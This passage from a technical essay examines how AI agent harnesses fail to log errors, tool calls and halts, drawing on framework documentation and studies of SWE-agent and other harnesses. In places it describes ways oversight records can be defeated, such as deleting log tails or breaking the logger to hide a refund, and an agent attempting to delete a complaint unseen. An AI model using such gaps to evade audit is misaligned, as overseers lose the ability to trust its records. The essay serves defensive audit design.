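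*Proof of Execution* (2026) reports that another gateway and recorder added a similar delay, about 2.7 milliseconds per execution, including 0.8 milliseconds to seal the record with a hash. This increased the time of the smallest workload by 65.9% and that of a large concurrent batch by 4.4%, compared with calling the tools directly. These percentages depend mainly on how long the work took without logging, so the milliseconds are easier to compare between systems.

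### When the logger fails

Suppose the disk holding the shop's log fills up at 3 a.m. The harness can either stop the agent or let it continue without a record.

OpenTelemetry's error-handling rules forbid the library from crashing a running application because of its own errors. The rules are based on the assumption that users would rather lose telemetry than have the library significantly change how their application behaves, and this approach suits performance data.

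ai-tool-guard makes the same choice for an audit log. If its example logger can't write to the file, it prints a message to the console and carries on. A comment in the code explains: "Audit failures must never crash the application." The function that writes the record doesn't report the failure to the code that called it, so the harness can't react by stopping the agent. The compliance checklist on the same page nevertheless treats every tool call as logged.

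There are good reasons for the agent to continue. Customers are waiting for answers, and an agent that stops halfway through a job can, for example, issue a refund without sending the email that explains it. If a full disk stops the agent, anyone who can fill the disk can also shut down the shop's customer service.

The argument for stopping an agent when its logger fails is that it can otherwise spend money with no record. The fault that broke the logger may also have affected the agent, so the missing hours could be the ones an auditor most needs. Someone could also break the logger deliberately to hide a refund. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a proxy that checks agents' actions against signed permissions. It aims to log every call that reaches the tools, even when testers restart the proxy or take down the service that makes its decisions, and it counts any gap as a defect. This measurement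 is planned, and there are no results yet.

Control AU-5 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue requires an organisation to alert chosen staff within a set time when audit logging fails, and to take further actions that it has specified in advance. NIST's examples include shutting down the system and overwriting the oldest records, so the basic control permits either. An optional enhancement requires a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, unless the organisation has another way to log.

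A reduced mode would suit the shop. The agent could keep reading customers' records and drafting replies, but the harness would not issue a refund or send an email until it had saved the intent record. The harness can't apply the same rule to outcome records, because a refund has already gone through by the time its outcome is recorded. Instead, it can keep retrying the write and hold back the next refund until the write succeeds.

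Some OpenTelemetry libraries offer part of this. The Go library drops spans by default when its queue is full, but OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go*, the source file for that queue, has a setting that makes the program wait instead. Even then, the record may not reach the disk. The alert that AU-5 requires also has to travel by a route that doesn't depend on the broken log. OpenTelemetry's *Self-Observability* recommends that the libraries publish measurements of their own processors and exporters. The shop could use these measurements to warn staff before the queue overflows.

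### Checks that need only the log

An auditor who has only the log can run four checks on it. Each can reveal particular kinds of gap, but none can prove that the log is complete, as a later section explains.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken links: each entry contains the correct hash of the one before | An edit, deletion or reordering within the log | Entries deleted from the end; records lost before hashing |
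| Matched pairs: every intent has an outcome, and every outcome has an intent | An action in progress during a crash; an outcome that the harness failed to save; an action with no recorded authorisation | An action with neither record |
| Entry count at close: the final entry states how many entries there should be | Entries lost after the harness counted them | Events that never became entries |
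| Heartbeats: the harness writes an entry at fixed intervals, even when idle | A period when the logger wasn't working | A fault that affects only one type of record |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) includes a short test of the first check on a log with signed, hash-chained entries. The chain exposed a forged signature and changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or argument hash. It didn't expose the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

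Whether the hash links show that a record is missing also depends on where the system computes them. If the harness computes the hash when it creates each record, a record that later drops out of the queue leaves a visible break between its neighbours. If the storage system computes the hashes on arrival, the surviving records form an unbroken chain and the loss doesn't show. A crash that wipes the whole queue leaves no break in either case, because the lost records were the last ones.

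Checking the count at close can reveal missing entries at the end of the log. In Sharif's format, the closing record must contain a hash that covers all the session's links, and should contain the number of records. But none of the draft's eight checks for validators compares either value with the log, so the shop would have to add that comparison. Someone who deletes the last entries can also delete the closing record, which makes the session look like one that crashed (a later section covers sessions that end this way). Sharif recommends keeping a copy of the closing hash in a separate append-only system, so that a shortened log would no longer match it.

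The shop would have to write the check for matched pairs as well. The check should flag an unmatched intent record only after the action's time limit has passed, since the action may still be in progress. It is impossible on a log like ai-tool-guard's, which records whether a call was allowed but has no field for whether the tool then succeeded or failed. The example query function in ai-tool-guard also silently skips lines it can't parse, so an entry left half-written by a crash would be missing from the results. An auditor's version should report those lines, since they may be the only sign of the action that was in progress.

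If no complaints arrive between 3 and 4 a.m., the log for that hour is empty whether the agent was idle or the logger had failed. With a heartbeat every minute, an empty hour means a failure. Sharif's list of lifecycle events has no heartbeat, so the shop would have to define one. Heartbeats should follow the same route to storage as ordinary records, because a separate timer that wrote directly to disk would keep writing heartbeats while a full queue dropped refund records. If each heartbeat includes the number of entries so far, the auditor can narrow a loss to the minute, even in a session that never closed.

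## Why errors go unrecorded

A log can omit an error even when its buffer and disk work, because the code that should have written the entry never ran. The cause is usually a few lines of ordinary code. The shop's refund tool illustrates these faults, and SWE-agent, a coding harness, shows how often one of them can occur in practice.

### Errors that skip the log call

The simplest way to log a refund is to do it afterwards:

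```
result = payments.refund(order, amount)
log("refund", order, amount, result)
```

When a refund fails, the payment library usually raises an exception, a signal that stops the current code and sends the program to the nearest code for handling errors. The second line never runs, so the log contains every refund that succeeded and none that failed. The hook in Anthropic's kit that runs only after a tool succeeds has the same effect. A safer version writes an intent record first and gives each ending its own entry:

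```
log_intent(number, "refund", order, amount)
try:
    result = payments.refund(order, amount, number)
except Timeout:
    log_outcome(number, "timeout")
    raise
except Exception as error:
    log_outcome(number, "failure", error)
    raise
else:
    log_outcome(number, "success", result)
```

Each `raise` passes the exception on, so the rest of the harness still receives the refund error. The success entry has to go in the `else` block. If it were in the `try` block and the disk were full, writing it would raise an exception, and the code would try to record a paid refund as a failure.

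Even when an error is recorded, the entry can be nearly useless. In the example code for Yu's audit wrapper, the entry written before an action includes the time and the session. The error entry sets only the action, the phase and the error's details, leaving the other fields at their defaults. Unless those defaults supply a real time and session, an auditor can't tell when the failure happened or in which run.

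Sometimes the exception never reaches the logging code, because the tool has already dealt with it:

```
def refund(order, amount):
    try:
        return payments.refund(order, amount)
    except PaymentError:
        return "Refunds are unavailable right now."
```

When a tool function catches an exception and returns the error message as a normal result, programmers call it swallowing the exception. In ordinary software this is often carelessness, but an agent's developer may do it deliberately because the model needs some text to react to and an uncaught exception could end the run. Since the function returns normally, the harness records the call as a success, and the failure appears only in the text of the result. If a refund fails this way, a search for failed refunds won't find it.

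A tool can avoid this by returning a status field along with the text, but the harness has to be written to look for it in the right place. ZeroClaw, the framework Yu examined, has three separate pieces of code for limiting how often the agent can act, and each reports a refusal differently. One returns a result marked as unsuccessful, one returns the value "false" with a short message, and one returns an error. A wrapper that checked only for a returned error would log the other two refusals as successes.

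Even the careful version of the refund code can fail to record an outcome if the refund is cancelled. Many harnesses can run several tool calls at once. Hermes Agent, for example, runs them either in sequence or concurrently, according to Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals*. Suppose the shop's agent starts a refund and an email together, and the email fails. Some ways of running tasks in parallel, such as Python's task groups, then cancel whatever is still running. Since version 3.8, Python has signalled a cancellation with an exception that `except Exception` deliberately doesn't catch. The refund would therefore leave only its intent record, with none of the three outcome entries.

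Cancelling the wait doesn't cancel the refund, because the payment service may already have the request. The harness should catch the cancellation, record that the outcome is unknown, and then let the cancellation continue. Sharif's format has no outcome value for this either, so the shop would have to put it in the details.

### Retries, fallbacks and late replies

The library that connects the harness to the payment service may try again by itself when the network fails:

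```
for attempt in 1, 2, 3:
    try:
        return send(refund_request)
    except NetworkError:
        wait()
raise RefundFailed
```

If a library retries a €40 refund request and the third attempt succeeds, the harness receives one confirmation and logs one refund. But the network may have failed after the service received the earlier requests. If all three carried the same request number and the service treats repeats as one request, the customer still gets €40. If the library creates a new number for each attempt, the customer could get €120, and the only hint in the log would be that the refund took unusually long.

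Symbolica sells a platform for building agents. Its *Operational Errors* says the platform already retries most failures, with increasing and slightly random waits, and that an error reaches the developer's code only after those retries run out. Developers don't have to write their own retry loops, but a log kept in their code will count exhausted retries and miss the failures that a retry fixed. The shop can avoid this problem by turning off automatic retries in its payment library and retrying in the harness, which can log each attempt separately. If it can't turn them off, it needs the library to report each attempt.

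A fallback retries a failed operation by a different route. If the shop's main payment service fails, its refund tool might use a second one and return only the second result. The log then shows an ordinary refund, and an auditor checking for a double payment would have no reason to contact the first service. Similarly, if the harness switches models because the usual one is unavailable, but every record takes the model's name from the settings file, an auditor will attribute the run's mistakes to the wrong model. In Hermes Agent, the component that handles retries and fallback models also keeps the session history, so it at least has the information needed to record a switch.

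Even a log that records both attempts may not show how they are related. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The reader then has to infer that the second attempt replaced the first. The entry for a fallback should therefore include the number of the failed attempt.

Time-outs can also lose information, because the harness usually closes the connection when its timer expires and tells the model that the call timed out. If the payment service sends its reference number and confirmation a second later, the harness doesn't receive them. A connection that drops after the request is sent also leaves the outcome unknown. The refund code above would record the dropped connection as a failure even though the customer may have the money, so the shop should treat it as a time-out.

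### The replies that SWE-agent refused

A harness can also reject a model's reply before running any tool, as SWE-agent does when a reply contains several tool calls. In a run that Dai and colleagues describe, the model sent three calls at once. SWE-agent ran none of them and returned an error message that began "Your last output included multiple tool calls!" and asked for a single call, which the model then sent. The saved record contains only the last two of the four messages in this exchange.

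The record looked complete because the surviving messages were accurate and in order, with each requested action followed by a result. A check for unmatched pairs would not reveal the refused calls, which had neither an intent record nor an outcome record. In these runs, GPT-5.5 also sent tool calls without any accompanying text, so it left no remarks that might have hinted at an earlier refusal.

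The set had fourteen coding tasks, each run twice. The gaps mentioned earlier, in 19 of these 28 runs, amounted to 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9.0%). For 21 of those calls, the model had sent several at once, and for 14 it had added a "timeout" argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. Dai and colleagues couldn't explain the other two.

Leaving the 35 refused calls out of the record hides what the model tried to do, but it doesn't hide any file changes, because the calls never ran. Suppose the shop's harness worked the same way, and the model sent one reply with a €40 refund, an email and an order to delete the customer's complaint. After the refusal, the model sends only the refund. An auditor would see a cautious agent issuing a refund and would never learn about the attempted deletion. The auditor would also misread the next step. SWE-agent included its error message in the following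 request to the model, so the model was responding to text that isn't in the record.

How often the gap occurred depended heavily on the model. Dai and colleagues also classified what was wrong with each unaltered record, and counted a record as misleading if it was missing model output or had text attributed to the wrong author.

| Model running in SWE-agent | Runs | Misleading records |
|---|---|---|
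| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 15 |

(The last figure is 15 rather than 19 because its check has minimum thresholds, and four of the records with missing calls fell below them.) DeepSeek's model sometimes sent as many as seven calls in one reply. A company could therefore test SWE-agent's records with one model, find them nearly complete, then switch to another model and lose far more calls without changing the harness.

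*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness that answers each malformed reply from the model with an error message until it gets a valid one. To keep the text short, the harness then omits all past error messages except the first from what the model reads. Trimming other old material improved results. SWE-agent solved 18% of a set of 300 programming problems when the model saw only the last five tool outputs in full, and 15% when it saw the whole history.

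That describes what the model reads, not what the harness saves, so it doesn't by itself explain the gaps that Dai and colleagues found two years later. But it is easy to use the same record for both, because the conversation is already in memory in a convenient format and saving it at the end of a run takes one line of code. Anything the harness has removed from the conversation to help the model is then missing from the log too. The harness needs a separate log that it keeps adding to even when it shortens the conversation.

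### Gaps in other harnesses

Dai and colleagues ran four other coding harnesses and found fewer problems, some of which involved errors that the harness had recorded misleadingly.

When a model sends aider a badly formatted edit, aider prints an explanation of the fault and sends it back to the model. The explanation is recorded, but in a position where it looks like the model wrote it. SWE-agent does the same in at least one case, storing its own message about a time-out as the model's. An auditor could read the harness's words and conclude that the model had noticed the fault and reported it honestly.

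Cline repairs some malformed replies without asking the model again. If a tool call's arguments aren't valid JSON, the text format these calls use, Cline corrects them and records the corrected call. The repair will usually preserve the call's intended meaning, but if it changed an amount or a file name, the record would not show that the original was different.

Cline's records can also contain less or more than the model saw. In 6 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model received a long file in full, but the record contained only a shortened version. In some runs with DeepSeek's model, Cline cut a tool's output to 8,000 characters before sending it to the model but saved the full text. If the agent then made a mistake because a warning lay beyond the cut, someone reading the record could conclude that the model had read the warning and ignored it.

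A harness can do better. Dai and colleagues found no messages missing from opencode's records across 84 unaltered runs with Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. But all of this evidence comes from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and five harnesses are too few to estimate how common such gaps are.

Research on agents' mistakes often relies on the same kind of saved record. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) used 3,977 of these records, from eight coding agents working on 500 real software problems, to study how Python errors during a run affect the agent's later steps and the quality of its final answer. Such a study can count only the errors that a harness saved, so its totals are a minimum.

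### Why development misses these gaps

Some error paths run so rarely that testing never reaches them. If a path occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs never reach it is (1 − p)^n. For a path that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 200 test runs have about an 82% chance of missing it (0.999^200). A 95% chance of reaching it at least once requires about 3,000 test runs. An agent that handles 100 complaints a night does that many real runs in about a month, so the first run to use the path will probably involve a real customer.

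A harness has many such paths. If it has 20, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being reached in a run, 200 test runs would reach three or four of them on average. The developers might check those, find their log entries correct, and conclude that error logging works, even though about 16 paths are still untested.

A short test that finds no misleading records proves little. None of the six SWE-agent records with Claude Haiku 4.5 was misleading, but if the true rate were the same as with Claude Sonnet 5 (4 in 28), the formula gives about a 40% chance that none of the six would be misleading.

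Errors are often less likely in testing than in production. Developers usually replace the payment service with a stand-in that confirms every refund immediately. Because the stand-in never times out, ordinary test runs never reach the code that handles time-outs, however many times they are repeated. A later section covers tests that cause errors deliberately.

Rarity can't explain SWE-agent's gaps, though. At the rate seen with GPT-5.5, the chance of ten runs without a gap would be less than 1 in 80,000, so anyone who regularly used SWE-agent with that model must have triggered the fault many times. A developer who reads the saved file sees what looks like a complete record of a run that usually finished its task, and has no list of the calls that should be there. An automated test that checks only whether the agent solved the problem will also pass. To catch the fault, a test has to compare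 the record with what the model sent.

Developers also seem to write error handling in many more places than they write logging. Yu searched ZeroClaw's 200 source files for typical code of each kind and found error handling in 161 and logging in 68, so at least 93 files handle errors without logging anything themselves. These files may not all be gaps, because a file can pass an error to another part of the program that logs it. But the logging of many errors then depends on code elsewhere, which may have been written by someone who didn't know about them. Retry code alone appeared in 57 files. ZeroClaw had no dedicated audit trail of tool actions.

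### What older research on error handling adds

Software engineers knew that error handling was a weak point long before language-model agents existed. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Some of the failures were catastrophic, meaning most or all users lost data or access to the service.

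*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2015), a shorter magazine version by the same researchers, attributes 92% of the catastrophic failures to incorrect handling of nonfatal errors. Many of the mistakes were trivial. Some error handlers were empty, and others contained only a comment such as "TODO". The researchers built Aspirator, a program that looks for these patterns in source code without running it. It found 143 new bugs and bad practices that the systems' developers then fixed or confirmed. According to the developer Gulati (2018), in *Paper Summary*, using Aspirator and fixing what it found could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in four of the five systems.

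An empty handler swallows an exception, so this part of the research applies directly to agents. The shop can search its harness and tools for handlers that neither write a log entry nor pass the error on. The search doesn't depend on p, because it covers rare and common paths alike. It would miss the faults in SWE-agent and cline, where the code deliberately rejects or repairs a reply.

Another finding from 2014 seems to contradict much of this section. The five systems' error logs typically contained enough information to diagnose and reproduce the failures. The errors had done their damage through bad handling, but they had usually left a record. (Mature software is not always so well documented: in 2012 Yuan and other colleagues had published a study of failures that left no log message.)

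Gulati's summary suggests that the logs may have been so good because these systems consist of many machines that send each other messages. If two of them lose contact, both can log it, so the event may still be recorded even if one machine omits it. An agent's harness has no second machine writing to the same log. The payment service may have its own record of a failed refund, and the model's provider may have a copy of a reply that the harness discarded, but an auditor has to ask for both.

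A conventional program follows instructions written in advance, so an investigator with the source code and the first error can often work out what happened next. But an AI agent's model may respond to an error in a way that no programmer planned. Suppose a shop's email tool times out after sending a message to a customer. The model might send the email again, ask another agent to send it, or write the message to a file for the staff. If it asks another agent, the customer gets two emails, and each agent's log may show only one. Without a record of the time-out, the request to the other agent also appears to have no cause.

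The harness has to save the exact error text the model received, because the model's next action is a response to that text. "Timed out" and "Timed out, message may have been sent" could lead to different actions. An error code is enough for counting failures, but an auditor can't use it to judge whether the model's reaction was reasonable.

A model's ability to recover also makes unrecorded errors harder to discover. The 2014 study began with failures that users had reported, but when an agent works around an error, the run ends as a success and users may have nothing to report. The customer with the broken kettle would probably have complained if she had received no refund, but she has much less reason to complain about receiving two.

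## Why halts go unrecorded

The harness is still running after most errors, so it can log what went wrong. A halt may end the harness too, and then only another program can write the record. But many halts leave the harness running and still go unrecorded, because developers often treat the code that ends a run as housekeeping and don't make it write a log entry.

### What detects each halt

The shop's agent can halt in six ways. Other agents can also halt when the model refuses the task, a loop detector stops an agent that keeps repeating the same calls, or an outside program kills the harness.

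| Halt | What detects it | Does the detector survive the stop? | Who can still write the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | A counter in the harness | Yes | The harness |
| Spending cap | The harness, or the model's provider | Yes | Whichever enforced the cap |
| Time limit | A timer in the harness, or in the program that started it | Yes, unless the timer's own process ends | The program with the timer |
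| Policy block | The harness, or a separate approval system | Yes, and the run may continue | The component that refused |
| Model refusal | The model or its provider | Yes | The harness, from the reply; the provider |
| Loop detector | Code in the harness that compares recent calls | Yes | The harness |
| Human stop | The control panel that takes the order | Yes | The panel (the order); the harness (the stop) |
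| External kill | The operating system or hosting platform | Yes, but the harness doesn't | The operating system or platform |
| Crash | A supervising program, if there is one | Yes, but the harness doesn't | The supervisor; the harness after a restart |

The harness normally survives the first seven of these, so a missing record usually means that its code never tried to write one. The turn cap is a good example:

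```
for turn in range(max_turns):
    reply = ask_model(conversation)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        log("run finished")
        return reply.text
    run_tools(reply.tool_calls)
return "Sorry, a colleague will get back to you."
```

The last line runs only when the agent has used up its turns. The customer gets an apology, the program returns normally, and the log ends with the last tool call. The audit wrapper that Yu proposes wouldn't record the halt if a developer attached it only to the tools, because the cap takes effect between tool calls.

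If the model's provider enforces the spending cap, the harness receives only a failed model call. *LLM error handling*, from the documentation for OpenHands' coding agent kit, covers rate limits, quotas and budget denials under one heading. If a harness logs all of them as "model call failed", an auditor can't tell an exhausted budget from a busy server.

A model refusal is easy to mistake for a finished job, because both end in a reply without a tool call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons* lists a separate value, `refusal`, for declined requests. A result of type `success` takes its stop reason from the model's final message, so a harness that logs only the result type could record a refusal as a success. If the model declines in ordinary words and the provider sends no marker, the harness has to interpret the text to recognise the refusal.

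Whether a harness can write a final entry when it is killed externally depends on the method. On Linux, a program can catch the termination signal SIGTERM and write an entry before it exits. It can't catch SIGKILL, which the system sends when memory runs out and which staff may use on a process that has stopped responding. The program that started the harness can see which signal ended it, but not whether a person or a memory shortage caused it. If the machine loses power, that program stops too, so a reliable supervisor has to run on another machine.

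### How halts disappear in current frameworks

No study appears to have measured how often agent harnesses record their halts. The closest work, Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), counts the stops themselves. It examined some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models classified independently, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. The incidents involve many kinds of AI system, and an unreported stop would probably count as no stop, so the figure is weak evidence about the quality of agents' logs.

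Perez also compared forty laws and other governance documents. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies what an organisation must preserve when it stops a system. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure, but its article on logging doesn't mention halts.

Technical guidance often omits halts too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and even rejected plans. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists events from incoming messages to permission checks and memory updates. Neither list includes halts. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes recording whether an agent tried to stop or escalate at each step, and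 whether the harness honoured the attempt. It doesn't measure whether existing logs contain this information.

The frameworks' documentation is therefore the best available evidence, although it shows only how halts can go unrecorded, not how often they do.

OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an exception called `MaxTurnsExceeded` when a run exceeds its turn cap. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that a developer can supply a handler that returns a normal final output instead. The example handler returns an apology about the turn limit and keeps it out of the conversation history. The calling program then gets an ordinary result, and the saved conversation contains neither an error nor the apology the user saw. The handler would be a natural place to log the halt, but the example doesn't do so.

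If the shop's program exits as soon as the reply looks complete, it may lose the record of the halt and, in the JavaScript version of the kit, also cut off saving the session. The save can finish after the last text arrives, so OpenAI tells developers to wait for it as well.

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, runs an agent as a graph of steps and raises an error when the agent reaches the maximum number of steps. According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the cause is often an infinite loop, but a complex graph may reach the limit naturally. An auditor can't tell from the error alone which happened. An older guide, LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, shows how to avoid the error by checking how many steps remain and returning early. The run then ends normally, so logging code that runs only when the error is raised doesn't record the halt.

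LangChain's hosting service can also delete the record of a cancelled run, according to LangChain's *How to cancel a run*. The default way to cancel, "interrupt", stops the run and keeps its record with the status `interrupted`. The alternative, "rollback", deletes the run's record and its checkpoints, and returns the conversation to its earlier state. Rollback would not reverse a refund that the shop's agent had already paid.

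A rollback can happen without an order from staff, because a developer can make it the automatic response to a new message sent during a run. A customer who writes "hello?" while waiting could then erase the service's record of the refund. The shop should use "interrupt" instead, or keep its audit trail in a separate store that a rollback can't reach.

Anthropic's Agent SDK names halts more clearly. A run that reaches its turn cap returns a result of type `error_max_turns`, and one that reaches its budget returns `error_max_budget_usd`. Both results also have a `stop_reason` field, but Anthropic explains that it describes the last model message before the error. For a capped run, it would probably show that the model had requested a tool. A developer who logs `stop_reason` because of its name, and leaves out the result type, won't have a record of why the run halted.

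### What a halt record needs

A sufficient halt record contains:

- the condition that fired and its version
- the threshold and the observed value
- who or what triggered the halt
- the actions in flight and what happened to them
- the time of the stop order and the time of the actual stop
- whether each sub-agent stopped

Suppose the shop limits each run to 600 seconds. The agent is handling a complaint about a broken lamp and has delegated a delivery query to another agent. It has just sent a €65 refund to the payment service when the 600 seconds run out.

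| Entry | Time | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 02:19:58 | Intent | Refund €65 on order 7752; permitted; request number R-0117 |
| 58 | 02:20:00 | Halt triggered | Run time limit, rules version 14; threshold 600 s, observed 600.2 s; triggered by the harness's timer; in flight: R-0117; sub-agent running: delivery agent, session D-31 |
| 59 | 02:20:05 | Run stopped | Ordered at 02:20:00, stopped at 02:20:05; R-0117: no answer, outcome unknown; D-31: confirmed stopped at 02:20:03 |
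| 60 | 02:26:40 | Follow-up | Payment service reports that it paid R-0117 at 02:20:07 |

The harness saves entry 58 before it begins the halt, so that a crash during the halt doesn't erase the reason for it. It can't complete the entry until the outcome is known, and determining what happened to the refund takes another six minutes.

The money moved two seconds after the agent stopped. If the log held only the time of the halt, an auditor comparing it with the payment service's records might conclude that the agent had ignored its time limit. Entries 57 and 58 show that the agent sent the request before it stopped. When the customer next contacts the shop, staff can also see from entry 59 that they need to look up R-0117 before issuing another refund.

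The version and threshold matter when the rules change. If the shop later raises the limit to 900 seconds, an auditor who knew only the new rule would think the lamp run had stopped too early. The observed value shows how promptly the rule stopped the run. Spending will often overshoot a cap slightly, because the final cost of a model call depends on the length of the reply. A run that stops at €0.51 with a cap of €0.50 is normal, but one that stops at €2 suggests a fault.

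An agent can take more than a few seconds to stop after it is ordered to. By default, a cancel request in LangChain's service returns before the run has stopped, and the run's status may still be "running" when the program checks it. According to Google Cloud's *Cancel pipeline runs*, a run is "Canceling" while the service cancels the remaining tasks and their resources, and "Canceled" only once it has finished. The shop's log needs the same distinction, since anything the agent does between the order and the stop is part of the halt.

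Actions still running when a stop is ordered need their own log field because the order often doesn't reach them. LangChain's *How to cancel execution* says that the framework's stop signal applies between steps, and that some integrations with outside services don't support it or implement it differently. *Agent error handling*, from the agent framework Genkit, says that a time-out or an abort stops only the local program listening for the answer, while the agent's turn continues on the server. The developer has to use a different command to stop the server's work. A program that logged "stopped" when its listener ended would record a halt that hadn't happened.

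The record has to cover sub-agents for a similar reason. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* documents a framework in which a new urgent message can cancel the current agent at the next safe point without automatically cancelling the agents nested inside it. If the developer also sets a time-out and it runs out, the framework immediately cancels everything, including the nested agents. Whether the message stops a sub-agent can therefore depend on whether there is a time-out and whether it runs out. In OpenAI's hosted Agents API, sub-agents' events are separate from the main agent's, and OpenAI provides a helper that stops listening when the main agent's turn completes. A log built only on that helper would miss anything a sub-agent did later.

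In its plan for shutting down agents under test, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may also have scheduled a later action or started a program that runs independently. It recommends that an independent verifier check whether the related work has stopped. It also warns that incomplete task records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. For example, if the shop's log didn't link the delivery agent to the lamp complaint, staff might have to stop every delivery agent to be sure of stopping the right one.

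### Halts in Sharif's format

Sharif's draft has no event for recording that a halt condition fired. Its lifecycle records allow seven events: session start, session end, pause, resume, configuration change, key rotation and trust-level change. When the lamp run reaches its time limit, the harness would have to record a session end, and the draft does not require that record to include the reason.

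An optional field called `trigger` can give the cause. The draft's suggested values include "scheduled", "manual", "policy" and "error_recovery". If the harness omits the field, a run that hit its time limit can have the same kind of closing record as one that finished its job. The outcome field may not distinguish them, because a developer could reasonably record the closing of the session as a "success". Even a harness that fills in `trigger` might write "policy" whether the run hit its turn cap, spending cap or time limit.

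The format has no fields for a threshold, an observed value, actions in progress or the state of sub-agents. When a person stops the agent, though, the optional override field can record who did it and why. The draft covers policy blocks better because it has specific rules for refused decisions.

The shop's harness can still record a halt in this format by writing a session end and adding the missing fields to the record's details. Sharif recommends that programs which process these logs preserve unknown fields there. An outside auditor would need the shop's documentation to interpret the added fields.

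### Sessions without a closing record

A crash or SIGKILL leaves a session with no closing record. Sharif calls such a session "orphaned" and says a monitoring system should write a synthetic closing record for it, with the trigger "crash_recovery".

The rule closes orphaned sessions, but it would record all of them as crashes, whether the cause was a power failure, a member of staff killing the process, or a spending cap whose code exited without logging. In the last case, a missing record of the halt would be replaced by one with the wrong cause. The monitor should instead record the cause as unknown, along with the last entry it received, any intent records without outcomes, and the signal that ended the process.

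Sharif also doesn't say how long the monitor should wait. An agent may stop logging for a legitimate reason, such as waiting for a human's approval. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, a run in OpenAI's kit that needs approval returns its pending tool calls and a saved state instead of a final answer. The program can store that state and resume the run later. A monitor that closed every session after an hour without log entries would report a crash whenever the shop's staff took two hours to approve a refund. The harness can prevent this false report by recording a pause, which the format allows, along with the approval the run is waiting for.

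If the harness restarts after the monitor has closed its session, two of Sharif's rules conflict. The harness must add an error record about the gap, but the closing record must be the last in the session. The simplest solution is for the harness to start a new session and refer to the old one in its first record.

The timestamp is also ambiguous. It should give the time of the event, but the harness could have stopped at any moment between when the last entry arrived and when the monitor detected that entries had stopped. The monitor should therefore record both times.

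A validator won't flag an orphaned session, because Sharif's check requires a closing record to come last only "if present". If someone deletes the end of a log to make the run look like a crash, the monitor may even write a new ending for it. But the draft requires any component other than the agent to identify itself in the records it writes, so an auditor can at least list all the synthetic endings and investigate them. A monitor that keeps its own count of entries can also detect that the log has been shortened.

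### Three explanations for a log with no halts

Suppose the shop's logs for a month contain no entry for the spending cap. The runs may all have stayed under the cap, a run may have reached it and kept spending because the halt failed, or the agent may have halted without the log recording it. A log that records only halts looks the same in all three cases, although the first is the only one in which neither the agent nor the log failed.

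The harness can separate them by recording the measured value regularly, even when nothing happens. In this example, the cap is €0.50, and the harness saves the run's total cost after every model reply.

| What happened | Last readings | What comes after them |
|---|---|---|
| The run never reached the cap | €0.31, €0.38, €0.44 | A normal closing record |
| The run reached the cap and the halt failed | €0.44, €0.51, €0.58, €0.66 | More tool calls |
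| The run reached the cap and stopped, but nothing recorded the halt | €0.44, €0.51 | Nothing, or a closing record with no cause |

If the harness compared the total with the cap before saving it, a run that stopped at €0.51 would leave €0.44 as its last reading, and an auditor would think the cap had played no part. Even if the total is saved first, a log that ends at €0.51 doesn't prove that the cap stopped the run, because the harness could have crashed just then. The supervisor's record of how the process ended can help show which happened.

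Each reading should include the threshold, because a run may have no spending cap. Anthropic notes that a run without limits in its kit continues until the model finishes on its own. A missing setting therefore also produces a log with no halts. Sharif recommends putting a hash of the agent's configuration in a session's first record. Comparing these hashes can show that two runs had different settings, but not whether either had a spending cap.

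Readings can also reveal a broken meter. If the total stays at €0.00 while the log shows forty model calls, the spending cap could never have halted the agent.

Start and end markers, which Nian and colleagues suggest for the same ambiguity about the phases of a run, wouldn't be enough here. A cap that no run reaches has no start or end to mark, so the shop's month of logs would be just as empty. The readings provide evidence for the time when nothing fired.

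Recording the readings takes little extra work, because the harness already writes an entry for each turn and can add them to it. However, a developer who sees the total rise on a screen can't assume that the log contains it. GitHub's *Streaming events* distinguishes events that its kit writes to the session log from temporary ones, such as progress updates, that it only shows live. LangGraph's count of remaining steps exists only while the graph is running, so the agent has to copy it into the log before the run ends.

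Other halt conditions need different readings. The reading for the turn cap is the number of turns so far, and for a loop detector it is the number of identical calls in a row. The time limit needs no extra field if the log gives the start of the run and the time of each entry. For a policy rule, the harness can record every check, including the ones that allowed the action.

A human stop has no measured value, but the organization running the agent can number its stop orders and have each harness reading include the number of the latest order received. If the control panel's log shows that staff issued order 12 but the readings stay at 11, the order never reached the agent. If the readings change to 12 but new tool calls keep appearing, the order arrived and the agent did not stop.

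## Measuring how much is covered

To find out what share of its agent's actions and halts are recorded, the shop needs a list of everything that can happen and a count for each item. Many organisations assume their coverage instead of measuring it. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, the incident responder Brandy Wityak describes clients who believed they were logging certain events but weren't. She gives no figures.

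### Building the inventory

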